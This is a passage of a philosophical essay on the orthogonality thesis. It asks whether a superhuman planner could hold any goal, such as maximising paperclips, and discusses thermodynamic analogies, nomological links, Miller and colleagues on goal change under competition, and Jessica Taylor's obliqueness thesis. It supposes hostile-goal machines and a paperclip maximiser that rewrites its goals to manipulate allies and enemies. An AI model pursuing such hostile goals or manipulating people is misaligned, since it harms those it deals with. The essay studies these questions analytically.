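An engine running between 600 and 300 kelvin can turn at most half the heat it takes in into work. The proof applies to engines of any design. If an engine beat the limit, it could drive an ideal engine in reverse, and together they would move heat from cold to hot without any outside work, which would violate the second law of thermodynamics.

To prove something similar about planners, the defender would need three things:

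- a definition of the job that is precise enough for calculation, such as Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence
- a physical or mathematical law that constrains anything that does the job
- a derivation showing that a planner with only the paperclip goal would violate that law

Nobody has produced such a proof. It is hard to see how one would work, since the laws of physics restrict, for example, how much energy a computation uses, but not what the computation is for. The proof would also start from the job, not from M, so it would no longer rely on the analogy with water.

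The defender could instead try to prove that no feasible machine could do the job without M. Results of this kind are extremely hard to prove. For example, most computer scientists believe there is no fast way to find the shortest route through many cities, but no one has proved it.

Repeated failures would be weaker evidence. Suppose many independent teams tried to build superhuman planners with simple goals, using very different designs, and every machine either planned badly or turned out to contain M. Engineers could then reasonably conclude that alternatives to M are at least hard to find, which would provide some protection until somebody found one. The variety of designs would also matter, since Dung says it is unclear how far his reasoning about reinforcement learning applies to machines trained in other ways.

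### Why a law of nature would be enough

Suppose our laws of nature guarantee that anything able to outplan humans cares about human welfare, but in worlds with different laws such planners may not. The link would then be nomologically but not metaphysically necessary. This distinction makes no difference to predictions about what machines will do, because every machine that anyone builds will obey our laws of nature.

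A nomological link would also be easier to establish, because nobody would have to show that M is what intelligence *is*. If the law covered everything that functions as intelligence does, it would cover functional duplicates too, unlike a metaphysically necessary truth about M.

The link would limit which machines can be built only if it were a law, like those of thermodynamics, that holds however a machine is trained. A reliable pattern would not be enough. If machines care about people because they all learned from human writing, an engineer can break the pattern by training one on something else.

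If the laws of nature could not have been different, as necessitarians hold, the two kinds of link differ little or not at all. Engineers would still need the same evidence to find out whether our laws include such a link.

### Goals that don't survive competition

Whether a machine can keep a goal may also depend on what is around it. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, distinguish two versions of the orthogonality thesis. Let C(i, g, e) mean that intelligence level *i* and final goal *g* are compatible in environment *e*. Then, for more or less every *i* and *g*:

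- Weak orthogonality: ∃e C(i, g, e). The two are compatible in at least one environment.
- Strong orthogonality: ∀e C(i, g, e). They are compatible in every environment.

Miller and colleagues argue that strong orthogonality is false, because an intelligent machine might change its final goal in order to influence others. Suppose a paperclip maximiser promises Alice a reward if she treats it well. Once she has done so, giving her the reward would only use up resources, so she doesn't trust the promise and treats the machine badly. If the machine can visibly rewrite its goals so that it hates breaking its word, Alice will cooperate, and the machine can expect more paperclips than before.

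In a stranger example, a paperclip maximiser expects to meet enemies. It makes itself detest green paperclips and lets everyone know, so that its enemies will make green paperclips to spite it and thereby serve its original goal.

Such changes make sense only if others can at least partly observe the machine's goals and if the machine cares how they treat it. Miller and colleagues therefore expect different results in three kinds of environment. A machine far more powerful than everything around it has no need to change its goals, and they say the full orthogonality thesis applies there. A machine with a few powerful neighbours will probably make some changes. Among many evenly matched machines that struggle to survive, each will give up almost all of its original goal, because any machine that kept slightly more would lose resources to its rivals and die. The survivors might end up with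 nearly the same goals.

Even if competition eliminated machines with certain goals, that wouldn't establish a linking claim, which has to hold in every possible world, including those where a superintelligence has no rivals. The surviving goals would be whichever ones help a machine win allies and deter enemies, and they needn't be good. But competition would affect functional duplicates as much as intelligent machines, because rivals respond to what a machine appears to want and what it does, not to whether it runs on M or N.

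### Possible, likely and somewhere in between

Even if a paperclip maximiser is possible, it may be very unlikely. The Effective Altruism Forum post that distinguishes "orthogonal" from "uncorrelated" suggests several reasons why capable machines might tend to have benign goals. For example, nearly all developers want them to, and giving a machine such goals may turn out to be about as easy as giving it any others. These reasons depend on what people want and how hard different machines are to build, so they don't require a necessary link.

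A necessary link, for its part, might leave the danger considerable. Here is another calculation with invented numbers. Suppose that M rules out hostile goals, that 90 per cent of superhuman planners run on M, and that each of the others has a 20 per cent chance of having a hostile goal. Then a planner chosen at random has only a 2 per cent chance of being hostile. But if people build 50 planners and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one is hostile is

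1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

Forecasts therefore depend on which machines people build and how many, as well as on which goals M allows.

In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor argues that intelligence and goals are neither independent nor completely tied together. She rejects "diagonality", the view that final goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases. She also rejects the strong form of Yudkowsky's thesis, on which pursuing a goal adds no difficulty beyond that of working out how to achieve it. (This is a different claim from strong orthogonality in the sense of Miller and colleagues, which is about environments.)

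One of Taylor's arguments is that intelligent agents revise their ideas of what exists. An agent's goals are usually expressed in terms of its current ideas, so when those ideas change, it has to work out what its goals now mean. Taylor thinks paperclips are natural to care about at roughly human intelligence and less natural above it. She may be right, but people who learn that tables are mostly empty space still buy tables. A machine with a complete theory of physics might likewise keep a rough idea of a paperclip that was good enough to run a factory.

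Another argument is that different combinations of beliefs and values can produce the same behaviour. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1 in 3 chance of rain. Taking an umbrella is worth 6 to her if it rains and −2 if it doesn't, so its expected value is 6 × 1/3 − 2 × 2/3 ≈ 0.67, and she takes it. Someone else thinks the chance of rain is 1 in 2 but values the umbrella at only 3 if it rains, so its expected value for him is 3 × 1/2 − 2 × 1/2 = 0.5, and he takes it too. In general, we can double the weight that an agent gives to some situations, halve what is at stake in them, and leave every choice the same. Taylor infers that if more intelligence changes an agent's beliefs, we should doubt that its values stay fixed. But this doesn't follow from the arithmetic alone, because a designer who knows how a machine works may be able to tell its beliefs from its goals even if an observer of its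 behaviour can't.

Her arguments are mostly about which combinations of intelligence and goals are natural or likely, and she says forecasters should pay more attention to these correlations than to what is merely possible. The arguments don't show that any substantial range of goals is impossible for a superintelligence. She guesses, "very intuitively and roughly", that values are about 3 degrees away from being completely tied to intelligence, though she says it is unclear what the number measures. Wei Dai replies in a comment on her post that as long as mature superintelligences could still end up with different values, and only some of those values match ours, it matters as much as ever which values they have.
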